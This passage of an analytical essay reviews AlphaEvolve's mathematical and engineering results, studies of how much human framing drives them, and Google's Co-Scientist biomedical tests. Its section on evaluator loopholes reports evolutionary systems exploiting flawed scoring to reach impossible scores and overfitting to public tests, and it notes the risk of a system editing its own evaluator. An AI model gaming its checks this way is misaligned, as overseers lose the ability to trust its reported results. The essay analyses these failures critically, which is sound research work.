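Davis had a more practical complaint about the complex numbers. Multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the true count would be between 50 and 144. Dumas and colleagues solved this problem within weeks, in the first version of their paper in June 2025, with a change of coordinates that keeps the number of products the same but turns all the coefficients into fractions. The resulting algorithm works in any number system that allows division by 2. Their later variant also reduces rounding errors.

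The method still requires many additions. The MaplePrimes contributor counted 1,264 in AlphaEvolve's original, before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues have since reduced the number of additions and similarly fast operations to a few hundred. Epoch AI lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem and rates it "moderately interesting". It warns that someone might solve it by using more computing power, without any mathematical insight.

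### What users have done with it in 2026

AlphaEvolve later helped lower the bound on the matrix multiplication exponent as well. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reduced it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. People reformulated the problem and designed a new optimisation method, and AlphaEvolve refined that method at the end. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reduced the bound to 2.37115924. OpenAI's bound of 9/4 that month was a far larger improvement than either, and it came from a different starting point than the approach AlphaEvolve had been tuning.

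AlphaEvolve has produced larger gains in software engineering. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used it to speed up software that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. After a day on 100 of Google's AI chips, a central operation in one encryption scheme ran 2.5 times faster than the experts' version, and two operations in another scheme ran 1.31 and 1.18 times faster. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion between number formats, because the existing format could already hold every value that occurred. The prompts had steered AlphaEvolve towards this kind of change and away from inventing new algorithms. Tests on random inputs could not guarantee that a new program was equivalent to the original, so a programmer reviewed the best program before merging it.

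People outside Google have had access to the same approach for most of this time. Davis notes that Asankhaya Sharma had released an open-source version, OpenEvolve, by the beginning of June 2025. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used it to fill a grid of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. They determined the exact maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones for an 11 by 21 grid. Other mathematicians had already proved that no grid of these sizes could hold more, so finding grids that reached the limit was enough to establish the maximum.

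They also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, at $15 to $30 each. Nobody seems to have published lower bounds for these sizes before. The search reached the maximum for only four of the seven sizes where mathematicians already knew it, which suggests that some of the new bounds can be improved.

*CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) extended OpenEvolve to large business programs. It measures which functions take the most running time and picks those to improve. On seven such functions in a large Java program, the average speed-up was 15-fold, although evolution beat a single LLM attempt on only five.

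AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026). Citing Google DeepMind's review of AlphaEvolve's first year, DigitalToday reports that the system helped cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30% and made the software company Schrödinger's models for molecular simulation about four times faster. Kohli, one of AlphaEvolve's developers, also mentions work on stabilising power grids, so far only in simulation.

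### The five questions

People chose the problems AlphaEvolve worked on. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it set records, and Google's engineers chose the ones about Google's computers. CodeEvolve is a partial exception because it picks its own targets, but it uses a fixed measurement to pick them within a program that someone has already decided to speed up.

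People also framed the problems. Gómez-Serrano and Tao advised on how to express problems for AlphaEvolve. For the data centres, engineers reduced scheduling to a problem involving two resources, built the simulator, and let the evolved formula rank only machines that could already run the job, so a bad formula could waste resources but not break anything. Google says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. Davis wanted to know how many hours and how many failed attempts each success took.

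Control over AlphaEvolve's steps was split among the scaffold, which fixed the overall cycle, the LLMs, which chose the edits, and the evolved programs, which determined where to search for an object. Davis considers the system "no more an agent than a desk calculator or the C compiler", because he takes an agent to be something that acts in the world, as even a thermostat does. OpenAI uses a different test for its agent level, but AlphaEvolve doesn't meet that one either.

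Checking was mostly automatic, which is why the mathematical results are reliable. People did more of the checking for chips and encryption, where passing the tests was not enough.

The sphere arrangement and many of the matrix methods were new to everyone, and the better ones would probably count as publishable research on the scale of Feng and colleagues. They satisfy the producing reading of level 4 if a new object is enough. It is less clear that they do if the central idea must also come from the system, because people supplied the plan of searching for matrix methods by gradual adjustment, and AlphaEvolve made that search work better. The scheduling formula may be a stronger example because the idea of balancing the two resources is visible in the formula itself, although it evolved from one that Google was already using. None of the results satisfies the originating reading.

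## How much of AlphaEvolve's success comes from the human set-up

People wrote the evaluators for AlphaEvolve's problems and often put advice in the prompts, so they deserve some of the credit for its results. Researchers have tried to find out how much by varying the advice, replacing the evolutionary search with something far simpler, and examining the edits that such systems make. Their results suggest that the human set-up often matters more than the details of the search, at least with the models of 2025 and early 2026.

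### Hints from experts

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and two colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too, which partly answers Davis's complaint about the original white paper. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems, improved on them for several, and fell short on some.

Researchers who tested AlphaEvolve found that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. This is their impression, and they give no numbers for it. But on several problems they ran AlphaEvolve with and without a hint, and the hint often made a large difference.

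One of these experiments concerned Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a plane with q² points, whose coordinates come from a number system with q elements. Each line in this plane has q points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on some line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points. When the researchers reran the experiment and told it that q<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q<sup>3/2</sup> points, and eventually several that reached the known bound. For q = 10,201 (101 squared), q log q is about 94,000 and q<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1.03 million, so the hint raised the number of omitted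 points about elevenfold, ignoring constant factors.

The hint contained no method. It may have helped because the LLM stopped refining a mediocre design once the prompt made clear that a better one existed, or because the exponent 3/2 led it to draw on a particular part of the literature. Either way, AlphaEvolve only rediscovered a known bound. The researchers could give the hint because they knew the answer, whereas on an open problem a user could at most make an optimistic guess.

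Other hints gave more information. One problem is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s so that, for every d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before its progress slowed. The researchers then suggested sequences that are roughly multiplicative, meaning that the sign at position nm is usually the product of the signs at n and m. With this hint, it reached 380 in the same amount of time, but the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

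A hint also helped AlphaEvolve set a new record on the problem of finding a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The score is the square of the set's size divided by n, and lower is better. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers with n = 6,166. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a known family of sets called Singer difference sets.

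AlphaEvolve didn't always need help. Without any hints, it raised a lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 in a problem that compares the number of sums in a set with the number of differences. In another case, the researchers thought they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain kind hold for polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. They had overlooked a consequence of that condition on the roots, and AlphaEvolve's examples exposed the mistake by indicating that stronger inequalities might hold. The researchers then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

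The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had taken the time to find by combining standard ideas in the right way. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This seems a fair description of their results, although it is easier to judge that a construction was within reach after it has been found.

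### Loopholes in the evaluators

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the evaluator. The researchers call this "cheating", but it requires no intent from the LLM.

On the first problem the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated an integral of that function numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions for which the estimate was badly wrong, so they got impossibly high scores. The researchers would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which leave less room for such errors.

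A subtler case involved the smallest number of triangles a graph can have for a given number of links. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one by its density of links and its density of triangles, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area meant a better score. But the true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that these lines reduced the measured area as much as possible.

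The researchers noticed the error because the score was better than the theoretical optimum, which a mathematician had already proved. They then wrote a new evaluator that relied only on how fast the minimum can rise between two points, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. On an open problem, they would have had no known optimum to compare the score with. Someone would have had to understand the evaluator well enough to distrust it, or check the final answer in another way.

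In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem in open-source systems that resemble AlphaEvolve. On programming-contest tasks, the systems could see a public score but not the private tests that decide the real result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the tasks on which the researchers checked them, so their public score rose while their private score fell. On one task, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests despite a better public score, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

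The evaluator for the olympiad tiling problem gave credit for near misses. Without such credit, even a correct evaluator can be unhelpful. One of the 67 problems asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width can all touch one another. The researchers scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched, which made the search faster and more successful. They also had to require that the cylinders touch within a limited region, because rounding errors could otherwise have produced false solutions with nearly parallel cylinders.

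### From a pattern to a proof

AlphaEvolve's output is a program or an object, so somebody still has to prove that a pattern in it holds in general. Other AI systems supplied the proof for one problem, which was to find small Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. In three dimensions, over a number system with p elements, AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, the set has at most 697 of the 2,197 points.

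The evaluator had tested the rule on many large primes, but this didn't prove it. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, which derived the formula for the sizes of the sets and proved it. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes, and then had AlphaProof translate the proof into Lean.

The systems could not complete the chain in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the sets, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. The improvements were also small. In three, four and five dimensions, the two largest terms of the formula matched those in an earlier paper, and only the smaller terms, which that paper had not focused on, improved. People chose the problem and passed the results from one system to the next, but the systems did most of the mathematics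 in the three-dimensional case.

AlphaEvolve's constructions also inspired two papers by Tao. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, it built complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians used simpler surfaces and added probabilistic ideas, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. On a problem about the entropy of random variables, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668. Its solutions to hundreds of variants looked like bell curves made of separate points, which led the mathematicians to a general theorem. Both cases fit well with the reading of level 4 as AI that assists people, because people turned AlphaEvolve's examples into the final results.

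### Plain sampling against evolution

None of this shows how much the evolutionary loop itself contributes. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing simple baselines with evolutionary search on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. They had no access to AlphaEvolve's code, so they used ShinkaEvolve for the evolutionary search. Each method had $20 of LLM use per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models with prompts that contained very little expert knowledge.

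They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple baselines. The simpler one sends the same prompt to the LLM about 2,000 times, runs all the resulting programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, the prompt also includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, along with their scores. Unlike evolutionary search, neither baseline selects the best programs to build on.

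Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Five of the problems give an idea of the range:

| Problem | Earlier bound | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
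| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher is better) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sampling in rounds beat the earlier bound on four of the nine problems, and so did ShinkaEvolve. Anyone with $20 and a good evaluator could therefore have found some of AlphaEvolve's improvements.

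On the kissing number problem, however, the baselines fell more than 150 spheres short of both AlphaEvolve's record and the earlier one, so low-budget sampling can't replace AlphaEvolve on every problem. But ShinkaEvolve did even worse, with 402, so evolutionary search alone doesn't explain the gap. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, and each of its programs could start from the best arrangement so far. Any of these might explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate them. It also included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

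The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the budget was too small, since evolution might only help over longer runs. Gideoni and colleagues point out that $20 is normal or generous for published work of this kind. They also note that Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment, later found a very simple system competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs. This weakens the objection, but it still seems to apply to some problems, such as the kissing number.

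Gideoni and colleagues also tested the effect of hints. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes advice to put larger circles in the middle, try hybrid arrangements and use particular optimisation routines. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs, but with a minimal prompt it did so in only one of three. The same advice made both baselines worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote it to correct mistakes their system tended to make. If so, a comparison in which only one system has a tailored prompt is weak evidence about which search method is better.

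### Changing what the system searches over

Changing how a problem was formulated had a larger effect than changing the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Each must be zero or negative at the origin and non-negative everywhere beyond some distance from it. The inequality limits how small the product of the two distances can be. Any explicit function that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on this limit.

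Mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 by adding a few Hermite polynomials, which are standard functions, and multiplying the sum by a bell curve. AlphaEvolve kept this form, which left three coefficients to choose, and improved the bound to 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding errors and allowed four more of them. The three methods they tested then all reached 0.3482, again for $20. The reformulation improved the bound by about 0.0039, roughly 20 times as much as searching within the original form.

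This comparison is a little lopsided, because the original problem had only three numbers to choose, which left little for any search to find. 0.3482 is also not a record, since other mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials, and some have announced 0.3102. But *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a second example that supports the point. AlphaEvolve itself reached 0.3216 when people switched it to that other family and had it search for the places where the function touches zero.

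The search can also matter a great deal. On an inequality about how closely a function combined with itself can resemble a flat block, AlphaEvolve first raised the bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.901564 with methods that follow the slope of the score. When the mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found that such methods worked well, added some techniques of its own, and reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. Much of the gain came from a strategy the system had found.

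### What the edits change

Final scores don't show whether a system improved a program by finding a new algorithm or by adjusting a few numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues investigated this with EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs of four open-source systems with five LLMs. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the 16 tasks consisted of six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. AlphaEvolve was not one of the systems, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

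An LLM sorted the edits into nine kinds: tuning constants, refining a routine, replacing a core algorithm, adding a component, making the code faster, fixing a bug, removing a component, tidying the code, and adding or dropping an external library. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a person's 74.5% of the time.

Tuning constants was the most common kind of edit, but some other kinds were more likely to improve the score. The odds of a better score were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core algorithm, 1.61 times for those that made the code faster, and 3.58 times for those that changed a library. The last figure is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits and the LLM had trouble applying that label. Only 1,075 of the more than 10,000 edits replaced a core algorithm.

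The total gain is hard to divide between tuning and new structure because about two thirds of the edits had more than one label. An edit that added a component often changed some constants too. Tuning did contribute, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

A separate experiment shows more clearly how much tuning can do. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had an LLM pick out the adjustable constants, typically six per program. A standard optimisation method then tried 24 settings of these constants without changing the rest of the code. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, they also compared the result with the best score the run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program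 from the middle of that run gave 0.886.

So a numerical method that uses little compute could often do the work of the later part of a run on a mathematical task. The experiment doesn't rule out that evolution found useful structure earlier, because the mid-run programs already contained whatever the LLM had produced by then.

The systems also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines they added matched a line deleted earlier in the program's ancestry, typically five iterations before, and this share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In one case, the LLM changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back, and later repeated the cycle. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix the 30% also includes comments and lines in which only the numbers differ, so the share of exact repeats is probably lower.

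### Handing over more of the set-up

"Human-framed search" seems a reasonable name for what AlphaEvolve does. Gideoni and colleagues note that people usually design the search space and the evaluation in such systems and supply the expert knowledge, and these parts made the most difference in their experiments.

Some of this work no longer needs a person. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepEvolve, a system that automates the expert's advice. Before each change, it searches the scientific literature and writes a short proposal for the LLM that edits the code. In predicting molecular properties, an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve only raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in 100 iterations, and its best program came from the first generation. DeepEvolve reached 0.815. The user still has to supply the problem,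 the evaluator and a starting algorithm.

AI has also had a small part in choosing problems. A literature-search system based on Gemini 2.5 suggested the problem about sets of differences on which AlphaEvolve set a record, although people then framed it and provided the code for Singer sets. EvoX, one of the systems in EvoTrace, changes its own search strategy during a run, and Pelleriti and colleagues mention other systems that evolve the space of solutions.

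Letting a system change its evaluator is riskier, because it could raise its score by making the test easier. It would need another standard it could not change, such as a proof checked in Lean or a person's judgement about whether the new test still measures the right thing.

These experiments don't make clear how much of the framing stronger models could take over. On one of the 67 problems, a cheap LLM needed about twice as many calls as a more expensive one, and on the harder Nikodym problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. Better models may therefore need fewer hints. They might also reformulate problems themselves, since adding four polynomials and rescaling them is not a very deep idea. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test this. They fixed the formulation in advance and limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per program, which left it little room to reformulate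 the problem.

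## Google's Co-Scientist and its biomedical hypotheses

AlphaEvolve depends on an evaluator, which most of biology lacks. Finding out whether a drug slows a cancer, for example, takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. Co-Scientist, a Google system built on Gemini models, also generates many candidates and improves the best ones, but it compares hypotheses through debates between language models instead of using an evaluator. It gives the scientist a ranked list of hypotheses and a research proposal, and people do the experiments.

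Google's researchers released a preprint about the system in February 2025. Nature published the final paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), on 19 May 2026. According to Nature Asia, a paper on Robin, a system that also suggests follow-up experiments, came out the same day, and both teams said a scientist would always be in the loop.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

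A scientist starts by writing a goal in ordinary language, which can include constraints, preferences and earlier papers. Co-Scientist turns this into a plan, and a supervisor component breaks the plan into tasks and puts them in a queue. Several copies of the other components take tasks from the queue and work in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) lists six of these components, each a Gemini model with its own instructions:

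- Generation reads the literature and proposes initial hypotheses.
- Proximity groups similar hypotheses, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same idea.
- Reflection reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's reviewer would.
- Ranking runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs.
- Evolution refines and combines the hypotheses that are doing well.
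- Meta-review looks for patterns across the reviews and debates, passes them on as advice to the other components, and writes the final proposal.

According to the preprint, reflection's most thorough type of review splits a hypothesis into its underlying assumptions and checks each one separately. This can expose an error that is easy to miss in a fluent summary. Evolution adds its versions as new entries and keeps the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. Scientists can also step in during a run by adding their own hypotheses or reviews, or by changing the goal.

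According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses. Co-Scientist's components can search the web and consult databases of molecules and proteins. New Scientist reported in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) that first ideas appear within 15 minutes, but a full run can last days.

### How the tournament rates hypotheses

In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. It first writes a multi-turn scientific debate for leading hypotheses, but makes only a single quick comparison for weaker ones. The results update the hypotheses' ratings under the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess.

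A new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If hypothesis A has rating R<sub>A</sub> and its opponent B has R<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is the limit on how much a rating can change in one match. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is compared with one rated 1,400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, which raises it to 1,224 and lowers its opponent to 1,376. If it loses, it drops only about 8 points, because its expected score was already low.

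An Elo rating therefore summarises how often a hypothesis beats the others in the same pool when a single language model compares them. Unlike a win in chess, which is a matter of fact, a win here means only that the model rated one argument as more convincing than another.

### What the ratings are worth

The preprint checks the ratings against GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers were right more often, and its top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. So the ratings do track correctness on questions with known answers, though the model could answer many of these by itself. Untested hypotheses are harder to judge, because nobody yet knows the fact that would decide between two of them.

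The researchers then tracked the ratings during runs on 203 research goals. The best rating and the average of the top ten both kept rising as the system used more computation, with no sign of levelling off.

Some of that rise would happen even if the hypotheses never improved. A match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average stays at 1,200 while the ratings spread out. If a judge tossed a coin to decide matches among 100 equally good hypotheses, with K at 32, the luckiest would probably be above 1,300 after a few dozen matches each. Direct matches in which late hypotheses beat early ones would be more convincing, especially if the judge were not part of the system.

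Google also used the ratings to compare Co-Scientist with people and other models. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 difficult goals, along with their own best guesses at a solution. With enough computation, Co-Scientist's hypotheses were rated higher than both the experts' guesses and the answers of models such as OpenAI's o1. But the judge was again a Gemini model, and Co-Scientist had revised its hypotheses over many rounds in response to criticism from that kind of judge. The experts had no such chance to adapt their guesses, so the comparison with them is fairly weak evidence that Co-Scientist's hypotheses were better science.

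In a separate blinded evaluation, human experts compared Co-Scientist's output with that of other models on 11 of the goals. They rated Co-Scientist highest, at 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, according to the preprint. Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best, so the experts often preferred another model's answer. The sample was also very small, and the ratings are only expert opinions of untested ideas.

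*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, ranks the kinds of evidence that can support such a system's claims. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments. Human judgement is in the bottom band, along with the opinions of models. The survey cites ChemCrow, a chemistry system, as a warning, because its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones as an evaluator.

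The tournament can still be useful. A laboratory can test only a few ideas out of hundreds, so a ranking that is somewhat better than chance saves it time and money. But the ratings can't establish that any particular hypothesis is true, so Google's researchers turned to three laboratory tests, all of which involved experts.

### Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

The first test was drug repurposing: finding an existing drug that could treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for a drug that would stop AML cells from multiplying, specifying the MOLM-13 cell line, and for concentrations to test in the laboratory.

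The standard measure in such tests is the IC50, the concentration at which a drug cuts cell growth or survival by half. A lower IC50 is better because a patient's blood can carry only a limited amount of a drug.

Co-Scientist's suggestions fell into two groups. The first group already had some preclinical evidence, from cells or animals. Experts chose five of these for testing, and the preprint reports that three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited AML cells. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 7 nanomolar, a very small concentration.

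A specialist could have predicted these successes. Binimetinib is a melanoma drug that blocks MEK, an enzyme in a growth pathway that many cancers depend on. Pacritinib, a treatment for a bone marrow disease, blocks the protein FLT3, and MOLM-13 cells carry a mutation in the FLT3 gene that drives their growth. The results suggest that the system gives sensible advice, but they add little to what oncologists already knew.

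The second group contained repurposing ideas that the researchers considered completely novel, including KIRA6 and leflunomide. KIRA6 had the strongest result. It inhibits IRE1α, an enzyme that helps cells cope with stress, and it worked on three AML cell lines, with an IC50 of 13 nanomolar in KG-1 and several hundred nanomolar in MOLM-13 and HL-60.

The KIRA6 result is the more interesting finding, but "repurposing" is a generous word for it because KIRA6 is a laboratory compound, not an approved drug. It therefore lacks the main advantage of repurposing, which is that doctors already know how a drug behaves in patients. The death of the cells doesn't prove that blocking IRE1α killed them, because a compound can have effects other than its intended one. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, but a useful drug must also spare healthy cells and work in a living body, and most candidates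 fail at one of these.

Co-Scientist's success rate is also hard to judge, because experts narrowed down its list before laboratory testing, and the test had no comparison list of drugs that specialists had chosen without the system. The second laboratory test did include such a comparison.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, tested Co-Scientist's suggestions about it on hepatic organoids, which are small clumps of liver tissue grown from human cells. Dolan (2025) reports in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that Peltz gave the system a single, carefully prepared prompt. In it, he specified organoids as the method and told the system to look at epigenomic effects, which are changes in how a cell reads its genes without altering the genes themselves.

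Co-Scientist proposed three classes of proteins that regulate gene activity in this way: histone deacetylases, DNA methyltransferase 1 and BRD4. Peltz tested drugs against all three, along with two drugs he picked himself.

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, while neither of Peltz's two drugs had any benefit. The best drug, vorinostat, is a cancer treatment that inhibits histone deacetylases. It blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

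Five drugs are too few to establish that the system chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five were going to work anyway, assigning three of the five to Co-Scientist at random would have given it both of the good ones 30% of the time. The test was still worthwhile because an effect in human liver tissue is a better sign than an effect on a single type of cell. Vorinostat is also already in medical use, so doctors know a good deal about its side effects.

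The liver fibrosis drugs that the system suggested may not have been new candidates. The Digital Speaker's *AI 'Superpowers' or Just a Super Search Engine?* objected that researchers had already studied all of them as treatments for the disease. Google DeepMind partly confirms this. It says that one of the two successful drugs had appeared in only a handful of papers on liver fibrosis, and compares finding it to finding a needle in a haystack. The idea that this drug might work was therefore not new, and what Google DeepMind describes is a very good literature search. Such a search can still be valuable, because a drug helps nobody if a few papers mention it and everyone else ignores it.

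Peltz concludes more broadly from the experiment that drugs that reshape gene activity deserve serious consideration for fibrosis, since they don't depend on a single pathway. Google DeepMind credits Co-Scientist's suggestions with pointing towards such drugs. By Dolan's account, however, Peltz's prompt had already set that direction. Co-Scientist made a narrower but still real contribution by choosing the targets within it.

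### How cf-PICIs spread between species

The third test, which involved no drugs, required Co-Scientist to propose an explanation. Google's researchers could compare that explanation with one that biologists had already found but not yet published.

The question was about phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect. Phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs) are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that use phages to spread to other bacteria, sometimes carrying antibiotic resistance genes with them. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), can build their own capsids but not tails. Biologists had nevertheless found them in many bacterial species and did not know how they got there.

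José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London led the team that worked out the answer. They found that cf-PICIs use tails from phages of unrelated species, which the team calls "tail piracy" (He, Patkowski et al., 2025, *Cell*). A capsid with a different tail can inject its DNA into a different kind of bacterium, so the same element can spread widely.

Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says that Penadés deliberately gave Co-Scientist a question his group had already explored in the laboratory. Two days later the system returned several hypotheses, and its top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with various phage tails to reach more hosts. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the team had not shared its findings with anyone. Penadés was so surprised that he asked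 Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the researchers were withholding their results because of a pending patent.

It is therefore very unlikely that Co-Scientist simply found the answer in a paper, but New Scientist pointed out that much of the answer was already available. In 2023 the same group published a paper on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and the material given to Co-Scientist included that paper. At the time, the group thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up tails floating outside cells.

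Given the 2023 paper, the remaining step is fairly short. Tails determine the host, cf-PICIs take tails, and cf-PICIs are found in many hosts, so perhaps they take many kinds of tail. The only obstacle is the belief that the tail has to come from the same cell. New Scientist suggested that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked this apparent restriction, which had held the biologists back.

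Penadés largely accepted the point about earlier work. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, and the system had put the bits together. This is a reasonable defence, since many human discoveries also connect published facts, and other biologists could have read the 2023 paper and made the same connection. But Gottweis and colleagues overstate the case when they call the hypothesis groundbreaking and write that the system had "only minimal background information", because that background, though short, included the most important clue.

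The popular comparison of Co-Scientist's two days with the biologists' several years is also misleading. Penadés's group spent much of those years on experiments to show that the mechanism was real, and Co-Scientist did none of them. If the group had not already done this work, the system's answer would have been one plausible idea on a list, and somebody would still have had to test it. It would be fairer to compare the two days with the time the biologists took to think of the idea, but none of the accounts gives that figure.

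Another weakness is that the people who wrote the question knew the answer. Even without meaning to, they could ask about the right puzzle and leave out anything that would mislead the system. Researchers starting an investigation don't know which puzzle is the right one. Penadés, Costa and Peltz are also all among the contributors to the Co-Scientist project, so none of them was an entirely independent judge.

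The other hypotheses on the list may be better evidence than the first. Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed the top five and found that some had opened new lines of research in their laboratories. *Sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the other four all made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. The group could not have steered the system towards that idea when setting the question.

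### What Co-Scientist contributed

People chose all three problems and did most of the framing. They named the disease, and for AML they also named a cell line. For liver fibrosis they chose the type of mechanism and the kind of tissue. Co-Scientist breaks a goal into smaller questions by itself, which AlphaEvolve does not do, but in these tests people had already set quite tight limits.

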